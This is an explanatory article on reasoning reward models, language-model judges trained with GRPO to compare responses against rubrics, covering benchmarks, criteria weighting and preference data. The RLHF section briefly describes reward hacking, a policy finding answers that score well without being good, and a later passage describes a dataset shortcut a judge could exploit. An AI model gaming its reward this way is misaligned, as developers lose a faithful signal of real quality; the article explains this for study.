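# Reasoning Reward Models That Judge Responses on Several Criteria and Are Trained with GRPO

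## What a reasoning reward model is

A reward model is a program that scores the answers of a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, so that developers can train it to give better ones. Most reward models output only a number. A reasoning reward model is a language model that reads a question and, usually, two candidate answers, writes a comparison, and then names the better answer. The comparison often covers qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and harmlessness one at a time. Developers train the reward model by reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and the training procedure makes those with high rewards more likely. The reward depends on whether the model's final choice matches one that somebody recorded beforehand. The trained reward model then grades the output of other models, for training or evaluation.

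The method in this form dates from spring 2025. Older kinds of judge, working on the same material, show what was new about it.

### One pair, three judges

That material is the preference pair, which consists of a prompt, two responses, and a label recording which response an annotator preferred. *RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual way to collect pairs, which is to show people a prompt with two answers and ask them to choose one. The answer they pick is called the chosen response, and the other is called the rejected response.

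*Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) includes a simple example of a pair of responses to compare. The user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark." Response B is "Common ocean animals include sharks, whales, and dolphins." The right choice is A because B lists three animals.

A scalar reward model reads each response separately and gives it one number. To build one, developers take a language model and replace the layer that picks the next word with a layer that outputs a score, written r(x, y) for a prompt x and a response y. The Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, turns two such scores into the probability that an annotator prefers A to B:

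$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Suppose a scalar model scores response A at 1.0 and response B at 1.5. The difference is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is about 0.38, so the model puts the chance that an annotator prefers A at 38% and gets the pair wrong. Training minimises −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)) over the whole dataset. The loss on this pair is 0.97; if the scores were swapped, it would be 0.47. Each training step therefore raises the chosen response's score relative to the rejected one's. Because the loss depends only on the difference, adding ten to both scores changes nothing, so a score is meaningful only when compared with that of another response to the same prompt.

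Real scores can be just as unhelpful. In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) gave a public reward model three explanations of Schrödinger's cat. A correct sentence, saying that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" made the sentence false, but it still scored 4.47. A longer version of the false sentence scored 4.66. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the correct answer has a 50.2% chance of beating the short false one and a 45.5% chance of beating the long one. The long version probably scored higher because of its length, but a developer couldn't learn that from the three scores alone.

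A generative reward model judges by writing text instead. The simplest kind is a prompted judge, an ordinary language model that is instructed to compare two answers but has no special training for the task. Mahan and colleagues gave the ocean pair to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta. Its reasons were readable but poor. The output went through helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, counted it in B's favour that B listed more animals than A, and chose B.

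A reasoning judge starts from the same sort of model but is trained to judge. On the ocean pair, the trained version of Llama 3.1 8B wrote that A lacked depth and B was more detailed. It then wrote that the question asked for two species and B named three, and it chose A. The text before the choice is the rationale, and the choice is the verdict. Mahan and colleagues trained the model with direct preference optimisation (DPO), not the later form of reinforcement learning. They had the model write many rationales, sorted them by whether the verdict was right, and trained it to favour the successful ones over the failures.

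Mahan and colleagues report accuracies on held-out pairs from UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they trained on. The untrained model scored 52.25% when it had to give a verdict at once, barely above chance, and 67.75% when it could reason first. The trained reasoning judge reached 73.9%. A scalar model trained on the same data did about as well, so written reasoning did not improve accuracy over a plain score on familiar material. On RewardBench, whose prompts differ from the training data, the reasoning judge scored 81.9%, against 78.9% for a judge trained to output its verdict directly. Reasoning also takes more computing time, since the judge must write a rationale for every comparison. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes generative judges as accurate but computationally demanding, and scalar models as efficient but limited on complex cases.

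### Two ways of rewarding a language model

Scalar reward models owe their importance to reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the procedure that turned raw language models into usable assistants. It has three stages. Developers first train a model on examples of good answers. They then collect preference pairs and train a reward model on them. In the last stage the language model, now called the policy, writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the policy to maximise

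$$\mathbb{E}\big[\, r(x,y) \,\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

where π_θ is the policy, π_ref is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, and the second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's output has drifted from the copy's. The constant β sets the price of drifting. The price is there because the reward model only stands in for people, and a policy under pressure to raise its score may find answers that score well without being good. This failure is reward hacking, which Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, list among the main limits of RLHF, along with the expense of human labels.

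Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward model with a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, the rule can be a comparison with the reference answer: the reward is 1 if the two are equal and 0 if they are not. For code, the rule can be a set of tests. The reward is easy to compute and hard to dispute, but it needs a task with a checkable answer, which rules out tasks such as writing a comforting message to a friend who has just lost his job. RLVR studies have therefore mostly used mathematics word problems, code and logic puzzles, as *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) points out.

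### The label as answer key

A rule can, however, check whether a judge picked the same comforting message as the annotator did. This is the idea that joins the two methods. Judging a pair has a short answer, A or B, and every preference dataset already holds one. In the notation of *RM-R1* (2025), each example consists of a prompt x, responses y_a and y_b, and a label l. The judge writes a text that contains its verdict l̂, and the reward is

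$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \hat{l} = l \\ -1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Reinforcement learning trains the judge itself, usually through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several judgments of the same pair of responses and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The reward depends only on the verdict, so nobody has to write example rationales. This is also a weakness, because a guess between two responses is rewarded half the time.

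In this setting, a judgment is "correct" if it agrees with the annotator's. It is easy to forget that these labels are subjective. Lambert and colleagues note that on older human preference sets, disagreement between annotators caps accuracy at 60 to 70%. To score 100% on such a set, a judge would have to reproduce the annotators' chance errors as well as their preferences.

Preference labels do not always come from people. *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025) uses about 420,000 pairs. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, labelled 80,000 of them, and a rule-based checker sorted right answers from wrong ones for many others. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used no human preference labels. For 17,000 everyday prompts, a language model distorted the user's request and answered the distorted version, and that answer became the rejected response. A judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret without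 knowing whose choices, or what procedure, produced the labels it is scored against.

### From verifiers to reasoning judges

Reward models that write out their verdicts appeared first in mathematics. In August 2024, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues' *Generative Verifiers* trained a model to check a solution step by step and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether it was correct. The probability of "Yes" served as the score. In one problem, two streaming services cost $10 each, with 20% off for a bundle. The solution overlooked the word "each" and priced the bundle at $8 instead of $16. A scalar model scored this wrong solution 0.999 out of 1, while the generative verifier, averaged over several rationales, scored it 0.0015. Two months later, Mahan and colleagues extended written reasoning to general preferences.

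In spring 2025, several groups began using GRPO to train judges at almost the same time. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presented DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own principles for each question, critiques the responses against them, and scores each response from 1 to 10. Its reward rule works with any preference dataset. In *JudgeLRM*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained models of 3 and 7 billion parameters on GPT-4 labels and tested them on human labels. Their 7-billion-parameter judge reached an F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 75.05, compared with 67.98 for the same base model after supervised training.

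*RM-R1* introduced the name "reasoning reward model" for judges that write long, coherent chains of reasoning. It starts with an ordinary instruction-following model, trains it with supervision on reasoning from a stronger model (distillation), and then applies reinforcement learning. *J1* offers a cleaner test of reinforcement learning, because it used the same synthetic pairs that an earlier judge, EvalPlanner, had learned from through DPO. At 70 billion parameters, J1 scored 69.6% and EvalPlanner 67.9% on a large collection of human preferences and checkable answers, a small gain of 1.7 percentage points.

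*Reward Reasoning Model* isolates the effect of written reasoning by comparing its judge with DirectJudge, a control with the same base models and training data that was trained to give a verdict with no rationale. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, compared with 90.9% for DirectJudge, but it scored lower on the hard chat questions, at 81.1% compared with 85.1%. Overall, the reasoning judge scored 91.2% and DirectJudge 90.4%. Written reasoning seems to help mainly when the judge must work out the answer to the question before it can compare the responses.

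*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, January 2026), from Alibaba's Qwen-Character team, calls RLVR on preference data the "mainstream approach" to training generative reward models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) used GRPO to raise the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter judge of short stories from 60.0% to 83.2%, while distillation raised it to 64.7%. The answer key came from a larger judge trained on Reddit votes. In the same experiments, policies trained with the more accurate judges were often worse.

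### The benchmarks and HelpSteer3

Four test sets and one dataset recur throughout the literature. RewardBench has 2,985 examples, each with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. Of these, 358 cover ordinary chat, 456 cover hard chat with trick questions and subtle failures to follow instructions, 740 cover safety, and 1,431 cover reasoning, meaning mathematics and code.

RM-Bench tests whether a judge can spot a subtle error when the style of the responses varies. It has about 1,300 prompts covering chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each prompt comes with three chosen and three rejected responses, and each set has one concise response, one detailed response, and one detailed response with formatting. *AdaJudge* (2026) describes the scoring as nine comparisons per prompt, where the "hard" ones pair a plainer correct response with a more elaborate wrong one.

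*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) covers 49 real-world scenarios of helpfulness and harmlessness with over 18,000 pairs of responses. It also includes lists from which the judge must pick a winner over several losers. Its labels come from GPT-4's scores, which matched human annotators on 75.4% of sampled helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of sampled harmlessness pairs.

*JudgeBench* (2024) tests judges on objective correctness rather than taste, in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Whitehouse and colleagues use its 350 pairs of GPT-4o responses and count a pair as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders.

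The HelpSteer3 dataset contains pairs of responses with preference labels. Unusually, it also includes critiques in which human annotators explain what is good or bad about the responses. Wang and colleagues train and test judges on this dataset, and *EnGRICH* (2026) compares judges' critiques with the human ones.

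## Choosing the criteria and the form of the verdict

Before collecting data, the developer of a reasoning judge has to decide where the criteria will come from and what form the verdict will take. These decisions affect each other. A judge that reads two responses side by side can fit its criteria to the differences between them, but a judge that scores responses separately needs the same criteria for each response.

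### Who writes the criteria

The oldest approach is a fixed list of criteria that the designer writes once. Constitutional AI, a 2022 method from Anthropic in which a model critiques answers against written principles, works this way. A fixed list is easy to inspect and amend, and it applies the same standard to every response. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) notes that this approach assumes global principles transfer to every prompt. That assumption is doubtful when the same list has to cover both a request for a limerick and a question about drug doses.

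Alternatively, the judge can write new criteria for each prompt. The criteria then fit the question, but the judge has to be good at choosing them as well as applying them.

The criteria can also come from outside the judge, either from a separate rubric generator or from the user. *Multilingual Rubric-Agnostic Reward Reasoning Models* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues) trains a judge in 72 languages to work with whatever rubric it receives. A developer can then improve or replace the source of the rubrics without retraining the judge. However, this approach usually requires running a second model, and a judge that relies on the rubric it receives will apply a bad one.

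### The chain of rubrics

*RM-R1* is the best-known example of a judge that writes its own criteria. The judge follows a fixed prompt called a chain of rubrics and first classifies the task as reasoning or chat. Reasoning covers mathematics, code and anything that needs domain knowledge or several steps of inference. Chat covers conversation, simple factual questions, rewriting and safety.

For a chat task, the judge writes a rubric suited to the question, gives each criterion a weight, and justifies both the criteria and the weights. It then compares the two responses against the rubric, quoting or summarising them as evidence, and ends with A or B. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself instead of writing a rubric, records the solution, and uses it to compare the responses for correctness, completeness and quality of reasoning. The rationale is that correctness usually decides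 such a comparison, and a rubric is little use if the judge doesn't have the correct answer. In the developers' ablation, the rubric instructions added 0.6 points on RewardBench, and the step that classifies the task as chat or reasoning added another 0.7.

One example compares two judges on the query "symptoms of sickle-cell disease". Response A is a bare list of eleven symptoms, including "painful red or yellow skin lesions" and "vision loss". Response B explains the disease, describes seven symptoms and recommends seeing a doctor. A judge trained by reinforcement learning alone, without example rationales, weighted relevance at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30% and clarity at 30%, and left out accuracy. It chose A, citing the wide range of symptoms, but the label favored B. The full RM-R1 judge weighted accuracy at 40%, comprehensiveness at 30%, clarity at 20% and helpfulness at 10%. It chose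 B on the grounds that skin lesions and vision loss are not typical of the disease.

The second rubric is plainly better, but the judge relied on doubtful facts when applying it. Vision loss is a recognised complication of sickle-cell disease, because the misshapen cells can block small vessels in the retina. Response B lists dark pigmentation of the hands and feet, which is not a usual symptom, and the judge did not flag it. Although the judge put accuracy first, it misjudged some of the facts and still earned full reward for its verdict.

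Some RM-R1 judges write no rubric. They are built on models that DeepSeek had already trained to reason at length, and their prompt only tells them to compare the responses and choose one. At 32 billion parameters, this version averages 81.5% over RewardBench, RM-Bench and RMB, and the chain-of-rubrics version averages 81.2%. The version without rubrics scores higher on RM-Bench (83.9% to 79.1%), where mathematics and code make up over half the prompts, but lower on RMB (69.8% to 73.0%), which covers helpfulness and harmlessness. The two versions start from different models, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the prompt, but one would expect this pattern if written criteria help mostly where there is no answer to work out.

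### Principles before critiques

DeepSeek-GRM, the judge by Liu and colleagues that writes principles before its critiques, does not sort tasks into types. For a prompt x, responses y₁ to yₙ, principles p₁ to pₘ and a critique C, the two steps are:

$$\{p_i\}_{i=1}^m \sim p_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^n\big), \qquad C \sim r_\theta\big(x, \{y_i\}_{i=1}^n, \{p_i\}_{i=1}^m\big)$$

A simple program extracts the scores from the critique. The subscript θ is the same in both expressions because one model writes both texts. Since the principles are part of the model's output, reinforcement learning can improve them together with the critiques. Without the principles, the 27-billion-parameter judge's overall benchmark score falls from 69.9% to 67.5%.

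Merely asking a model for principles achieves less. Liu and colleagues tried this before any training, on RewardBench's hard chat questions. GPT-4o scored 76.1% with no principles and 75.9% with its own. Gemma 2 27B, a weaker model from Google, improved from 59.1% to 64.0%, but its own principles slightly lowered its score on a test of instruction-following. The researchers then kept only the GPT-4o principles that had led to a correct score. With these, GPT-4o reached 77.8% and Gemma 68.0% on the hard chat questions. The filter used the answers to the test questions, so these figures show how much good principles could help, but not how a judge could find them without the answers.

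### When helpfulness and harmlessness conflict

A judge with several criteria must somehow get from several comparisons to one verdict. Shan and Shao write the usual rule as a weighted sum. If response y scores s(c_k, x, y) on criterion c_k, and that criterion has weight w_k, the total is

$$r(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, s(c_k, x, y)$$

For a pair, only the differences matter. Let d_k be A's score on criterion k minus B's. The judge should choose A when

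$$D = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, d_k > 0$$

Suppose a user asks for a diet to lose ten kilograms in a month. Response A is a day-by-day plan of 600 calories a day. Response B warns that this pace is dangerous and gives general advice on losing weight slowly. Out of ten, the judge gives A 9 for helpfulness and 3 for harmlessness, and gives B 5 and 9. A is 4 points ahead on helpfulness and 6 behind on harmlessness. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has the rest,

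$$D = 4w - 6(1-w) = 10w - 6$$

and the verdict flips at w = 0.6. With a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, A wins by 7.2 to 6.2. With a weight of 0.5, B wins by 7 to 6. The responses and their scores are identical in both cases, and either rationale would read perfectly well.

The scores can also change the verdict. If the judge had scored the diet more leniently and given A a 5 for harmlessness, the verdict would flip at 0.5 instead of 0.6.

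In *RM-R1*, the judge writes these weights itself, drawing on its original training and on the example rationales it learned to imitate. The developers first took rationales from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then used OpenAI's o3 to correct the wrong ones. They chose that order partly because o3 tended to stress helpfulness at the expense of safety. A judge taught by o3 alone might well have put more weight on helpfulness. During reinforcement learning, the reward depends on the verdict and not on the weights. Nothing checks the arithmetic either. In the sickle-cell example, the judge never scores the individual criteria, so its percentages are never used to calculate a total.

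A designer can settle the conflict in advance instead. The prompt in SUSTech-NLP's *UniRRM 8B*, the documentation for a judge released in 2026, requires the judge to include a safety criterion and give it the highest priority if it detects a safety, legal or ethical risk. If "highest priority" means that the safer response always wins, B wins the diet example however useful A is. But the prompt has no formula for turning priority into a final score, so the judge still decides how much weight to give safety. A strict rule would also make false alarms more damaging, because a judge that saw a risk in a question about sharpening kitchen knives would favour the response that refused to answer it.

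### Why a label cannot fix the weights

A single preference label contains too little information to push the weights towards the annotator's own. If the annotator preferred the diet plan, then 10w − 6 is positive, so w could be anything above 0.6, up to 1. With five criteria, there are four free weights and still only one inequality. If every criterion favours the same response, the label is compatible with any weights.

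More pairs would narrow the range of w if the weights were the same for every prompt. Suppose that in another pair A leads by 2 on helpfulness and trails by 5 on harmlessness, and the annotator chooses B. Then w must be below 5/7, and the two labels together put it between 0.6 and about 0.71. But a judge that writes new weights for each prompt can use 0.8 for the first pair and 0.3 for the second and match both labels. It also writes the scores, so an odd score can offset an odd weight. Labels for each criterion would rule out some of these rubrics but cost more to collect. When the only label is the overall verdict, a great many rubrics fit it equally well.

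### Rubrics that help and rubrics that mislead

Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, measured how self-written rubrics affect a judge's accuracy. They used GRPO to train two 8-billion-parameter models, Tulu 3 and Qwen3, as judges on 5,000 preference pairs. The original models then wrote rubrics for the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong response has the more polished style. Each rubric contained reasoning and a checklist of yes/no questions. The researchers recorded how much each rubric changed the probability that the judge assigned to the correct response.

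Most rubrics barely changed it. Among the larger changes, clearly more were harmful than helpful for Tulu, while the split was more even for Qwen.

That could have meant the judges were not using the rubrics. To find out, Kawabata and Sugawara sampled five rubrics per pair and had GPT-5 grade them from 1 to 5. They then selected 300 pairs that had at least one good rubric (4 or 5) and one poor rubric (1 or 2), and tested the judges with each kind.

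| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy, Tulu 3 | Accuracy, Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Good | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Poor | 39.6% | 49.3% |

So the rubrics do affect the judges' verdicts, and a poor rubric lowers performance roughly as much as a good one raises it. GPT-5 graded the rubrics partly on how well they separated the chosen response from the rejected one. As with the filtered principles, a "good" rubric is therefore partly one that points to the right answer.

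The C2 method needs only ordinary preference pairs. The starting model first judges a pair without a rubric. The margin is the log-probability it gives the correct response minus the log-probability it gives the wrong one, so a positive margin means a correct verdict. The model then writes 16 rubrics for the pair and judges the pair again with each. A rubric counts as helpful if it makes the margin higher than it was without a rubric and the new margin is positive, and as misleading if it makes the margin lower and the new margin is negative.

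Suppose the model gives the correct response a probability of 40% without a rubric (a margin of −0.41). A rubric that raises the probability to 70% (a margin of 0.85) is helpful. One that raises it only to 45% is not helpful, because the verdict is still wrong. One that lowers it to 20% (a margin of −1.39) is misleading.

For each pair, the researchers keep the most helpful and the most misleading rubric. They use these to train a rubric generator with DPO, with the helpful rubric as the preferred output. They train the judge with GRPO, giving it a rubric for some pairs and none for others. When the judge has a rubric, it must first label it helpful or misleading, and this label receives a separate reward. In use, the judge follows a rubric that it labels helpful. Otherwise, it discards the rubric and judges the pair again without one.

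Kawabata and Sugawara compared C2 with judges trained by GRPO on the same pairs without rubrics. They averaged accuracy over RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench with four responses per prompt. Tulu averaged 58.3% with C2 and 55.0% without rubrics, while Qwen averaged 78.5% with C2 and 74.7% without rubrics. Qwen's largest gain over the baseline was on RM-Bench, where it scored 87.8% compared with 81.3%. Qwen had averaged 75.0% before GRPO, slightly more than after training without rubrics, so its baseline is not demanding.

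C2 uses about two and a half times as many tokens per verdict as the GRPO judge. When the GRPO judge used the same number of tokens for majority voting, C2 still scored about two points higher on RewardBench, or slightly more for Tulu. Part of this gain may come from extra training, because C2's judge trained on over 14,000 examples, counting each pair's repeats with rubrics, while the baseline trained on 5,000.

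Removing the misleading rubrics from training lowered Qwen's average over three benchmarks the most, from 83.5% to 80.7%. Replacing C2's judge with the plain GRPO judge lowered it to 81.2%, and going back to the untrained rubric generator lowered it to 82.0%. Learning to reject a bad rubric therefore seems to help more than learning to write a better one. When nine in ten rubrics were poor, C2's Qwen judge still scored 70%, compared with 52% for the plain judge. The weaker Tulu judge sometimes rejected good rubrics. When nine in ten were good, it scored 51%, slightly below the plain judge's 53%.

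Training also cannot always replace a capable rubric writer. Qwen with C2 scored 78.5%, about the same as the plain judge using rubrics from a model four times its size (78.4%). In the same comparison, Tulu with C2 scored 58.3%, well below the plain judge's 70.4%.

### Pairwise, pointwise and listwise verdicts

A pointwise judge scores a single response, a pairwise judge names the better of two, and a listwise judge chooses among several. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends pointwise judging when each response needs its own score, and pairwise judging when relative quality matters more.

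Pairwise judging suits the available data, because most preference labels record comparisons. It also lets the judge detect when one response contains something the other lacks. But it can't assess a response alone, and it normally has to pick a winner even when the two are equally good. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of candidates. *IRPM*, a paper on training pointwise judges from comparison data, notes that 100 candidates can require nearly 5,000 comparisons (100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950). The added computation matters most when the judge supplies rewards during policy training.

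DeepSeek-GRM falls between these types. Liu and colleagues call it pointwise because it gives each response its own score, but it can read several responses together before scoring them. The same format therefore works for one response, two or many.

J1, the judge by Whitehouse and colleagues, has a pairwise and a pointwise version, and *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) lists results for both. On PPE Correctness, a benchmark of questions with checkable answers, the pairwise version scores higher, with 72.9% to 65.0% at 70 billion parameters and 59.2% to 53.8% at 8 billion. On JudgeBench, the two versions tie at 60.0% at the larger size, but the pointwise version leads 57.7% to 42.0% at the smaller one. This is probably because a pairwise judge gets credit on JudgeBench only if it is right in both orders, while a pointwise judge scores each response separately, so order can't affect it.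 Seeing both responses seems to help a judge find the better one, as long as their order doesn't sway it.

Hu and colleagues nevertheless favour pointwise judging. They say that generative judges do well on benchmarks but give disappointing results as sources of reward. They blame the pairwise format and the habit of writing criteria with the response in view. If a judge writes a new rubric for each response, it may score one essay on originality and the next on structure, so the two scores are not comparable. They therefore write the criteria from the prompt alone and apply the same set to every response.

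They tested this by prompting Qwen3-Max, a large Alibaba model, in three ways: to score directly, to write criteria for each response before scoring it, and to write one set of criteria per prompt. Writing criteria for each response improved on direct scoring by 0.3 points on RewardBench, 2.1 on RewardBench 2 and 1.7 on RM-Bench. Sharing the criteria added a further 0.3, 1.0 and 1.5 points respectively. These benchmarks have two, four and six responses per prompt, so the benefit of sharing grew with the number of responses, which fits the argument. But the benchmarks also differ in difficulty and subject, and three results are weak evidence of a trend. Criteria written in advance may also miss something specific to one response, such as an invented quotation, so the judge can adjust its score for anything they don't cover.

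Training a pointwise judge would seem to require scores from human annotators, which are expensive. Hu and colleagues manage with about 5,700 preference pairs. For each prompt the judge writes four sets of criteria. Under each set it evaluates the chosen response twice and the rejected response twice, on a scale from 0 to 10 in half points. The reward for a set of criteria is the share of comparisons in which the chosen response scores higher:

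$$R_{\text{criteria}} = \frac{1}{n_e^2} \sum_{j=1}^{n_e} \sum_{k=1}^{n_e} \mathbb{1}\big[s^{\text{chosen}}_j > s^{\text{rejected}}_k\big]$$

where n_e, the number of evaluations per response, is 2. Suppose the chosen response scores 8 and 6.5 under one set of criteria, and the rejected response scores 7 and 6. The chosen response wins three of the four comparisons, so the criteria earn 0.75. The evaluations earn rewards in the same way. The one that gave the chosen response 8 beats both rejected scores and earns 1, and the one that gave it 6.5 beats only one and earns 0.5. The criteria thus get a reward of their own, which they do not get in *RM-R1*, though it still comes from the preference label.

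The resulting 4-billion-parameter judge, CE-RM-4B, scores 89.0% on RewardBench, 79.8% on RM-Bench and 73.7% on JudgeBench. The 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge with the chain of rubrics scores 91.4%, 79.1% and 68.6% on the same benchmarks. CE-RM-4B's performance is partly due to its newer base model, which averaged 72.8% over RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench before it was trained as a judge and 81.1% afterwards.

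The choice of criteria remains a large source of noise even in the trained judge. When it scores the same response repeatedly, the variance of the scores is 0.18 if it keeps the same criteria and 0.44 if it writes new ones each time. This is a good reason to write the criteria once per prompt and use them for every response.

Hu and colleagues also used the judge to train a policy, Qwen3-8B, and tested the policy's creative writing on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests. The policy's score rose from 14.4 to 42.9 with this judge and to 37.6 with a judge trained without shared criteria.

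*UniRRM* trains one model to give pairwise, listwise and pointwise verdicts. The model analyses the request and its risks, then writes some criteria that suit any task of that type and others specific to the instruction. It then scores the responses from 1 to 5 on each criterion. According to SUSTech-NLP, users choose the form of the verdict by changing the number of responses in the prompt: two for pairwise, four for listwise, and one for pointwise, with a reference answer if they have one.

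The training reward gives a weight of 0.8 to correct formatting, 0.15 to the right verdict and 0.05 to the quality of the rubric, which a larger model grades. GRPO learns only from differences in reward between attempts at the same example, so the formatting term stops mattering, despite its large weight, once every attempt is well formed. The rubric grade gives the criteria a little supervision beyond the preference label.

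A single model is convenient for a developer who needs both to rank candidates and to score single answers. But UniRRM prompts the judge to fit its rubric to the responses as well as the request, the practice Hu and colleagues object to. So if two responses to the same request each score 4 in separate runs, they may have met different standards.

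## Preparing the preference data and teaching the judge by example

Once developers have chosen the criteria and the form of the verdict, they need preference pairs. They usually combine several existing datasets, filter out unreliable or uninformative pairs, and use a small share of the rest to show the judge what good reasoning looks like before starting reinforcement learning.

### Where the pairs come from

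The *RM-R1* judges learned from about 72,000 pairs:

| Source | Pairs | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Magpie Pro (Llama 3.1) | 29,682 | Reasoning |
| Math-DPO-10K | 10,000 | Mathematics |
| OffsetBias | 8,504 | Chat, aimed at length bias |
| Code-Preference-Pairs | 8,000 | Code |
| HelpSteer2 | 7,221 | Chat |
| WildGuard | 6,709 | Safety |
| Magpie Pro | 2,030 | Chat |

All the data except the mathematics and code sets comes from Skywork 80K, which combines 80,000 pairs from other datasets, labelled partly by people and partly by language models. About two-thirds of the 72,000 pairs concern reasoning, mathematics or code. HelpSteer2, labelled by human annotators, supplies a tenth of the pairs.

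Existing preference datasets can contain shortcuts. In one part of Skywork 80K, about 30% of the dataset, the rejected responses consistently contained a stray formatting marker that opens a conversation turn, and the chosen responses did not. The chosen responses were also typically a single turn long, while the rejected ones had several. A judge could have got these pairs right by looking for the marker, without understanding the mathematics or code, and rewarding correct verdicts would have encouraged this shortcut. The RM-R1 team removed this part of the dataset before training.

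For each pair in Code-Preference-Pairs, a model inserts a bug into a correct program, and the correct and buggy versions become the two responses. Comments that revealed the bug were removed.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *J4R*, built their own preference pairs from questions with known answers. They used MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and ReClor, a set of multiple-choice questions about logical arguments. They sampled 20 outputs per question from Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.3 models, checked the final answers, and paired correct outputs with incorrect ones. They excluded questions that the models always got right or always got wrong, because these could not supply a pair. This left about 10,000 pairs and required no annotators.

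HelpSteer3 is the main recent source of human preferences. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng et al., 2025) describes 40,476 pairs of responses from 17 models to prompts from real chatbot conversations. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions annotated the data. Annotators needed a relevant degree to judge science questions and software engineering experience to judge code. The team filtered out potentially unsafe prompts and responses, so teaching harmlessness requires another source, such as WildGuard.

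### What each kind of label teaches

A label based on a known answer rewards the judge for finding the mistake, but it contains no information about tone, clarity or tact. It also reflects only whether the final answer is right. ReClor questions have four options, so a model that guesses is right a quarter of the time, and some of the "correct" responses will have reached the right option by bad reasoning.

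Xu and colleagues tested how this training affects other kinds of judging. When they started from CompassJudger-7B, a model already trained as a judge, its accuracy fell from 83.3% to 77.8% on a test of helpfulness and harmlessness and from 70.0% to 67.7% on long answers to open questions, but rose from 64.2% to 66.9% on summaries. When they started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had no such training, all three scores rose by 4 to 12 points. Training on pairs with known answers can therefore improve the general judging ability of a model not yet trained as a judge, but it can weaken the chat skills of a model that already has them.

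A human preference reflects everything the annotators were told to consider. HelpSteer3's code annotators had to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A scalar model trained only on their labels scored 94.0% on the easy comparisons in RM-Bench, where the right response is also the more elaborate one. On the hard comparisons, where the wrong response is more elaborate, it scored 52.2%, little better than chance. It also scored only 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, compared with 66.7% for a model trained only on the science labels. That gap is only five of JudgeBench's 42 coding pairs, so the RM-Bench result is better evidence. Wang and colleagues suggest that the labels are better suited to everyday programming, where readable code matters, than to benchmarks that measure only whether the code works.

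### How often the annotators agree

HelpSteer3's annotators score each pair from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). They can't choose 0, though they can declare both responses invalid. Three to five people judge each pair independently. The team measures their agreement by quadratic-weighted Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

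O_ij is how often two annotators give the scores i and j to the same pair, and E_ij is how often they would do so by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Because the differences are squared, a disagreement between −3 and +3 counts nine times as much as one between −1 and +1. HelpSteer3's kappa is 0.890 overall, ranging from 0.857 for the multilingual pairs to 0.897 for code.

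These values are high, but they describe the data after filtering. For each pair, the team keeps the three scores that are closest together and discards the others. If these three span more than two points, the team drops the pair. The label is the average of the three scores, rounded to a whole number, and reward-model training excludes pairs labeled 0.

Suppose five annotators give scores of −3, −2, +1, +1 and +2. The three closest scores are +1, +1 and +2, so the label is +1 and the second response is preferred. The label doesn't reflect the two annotators who preferred the first response, even though their preferences were stronger than most of the others'.

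Under these rules, the three remaining annotators agree on the winner of every training pair. If their scores include both a positive and a negative one but span only two points, each score must be −1 or +1. The average is then −1/3 or +1/3, which rounds to 0, so the pair drops out.

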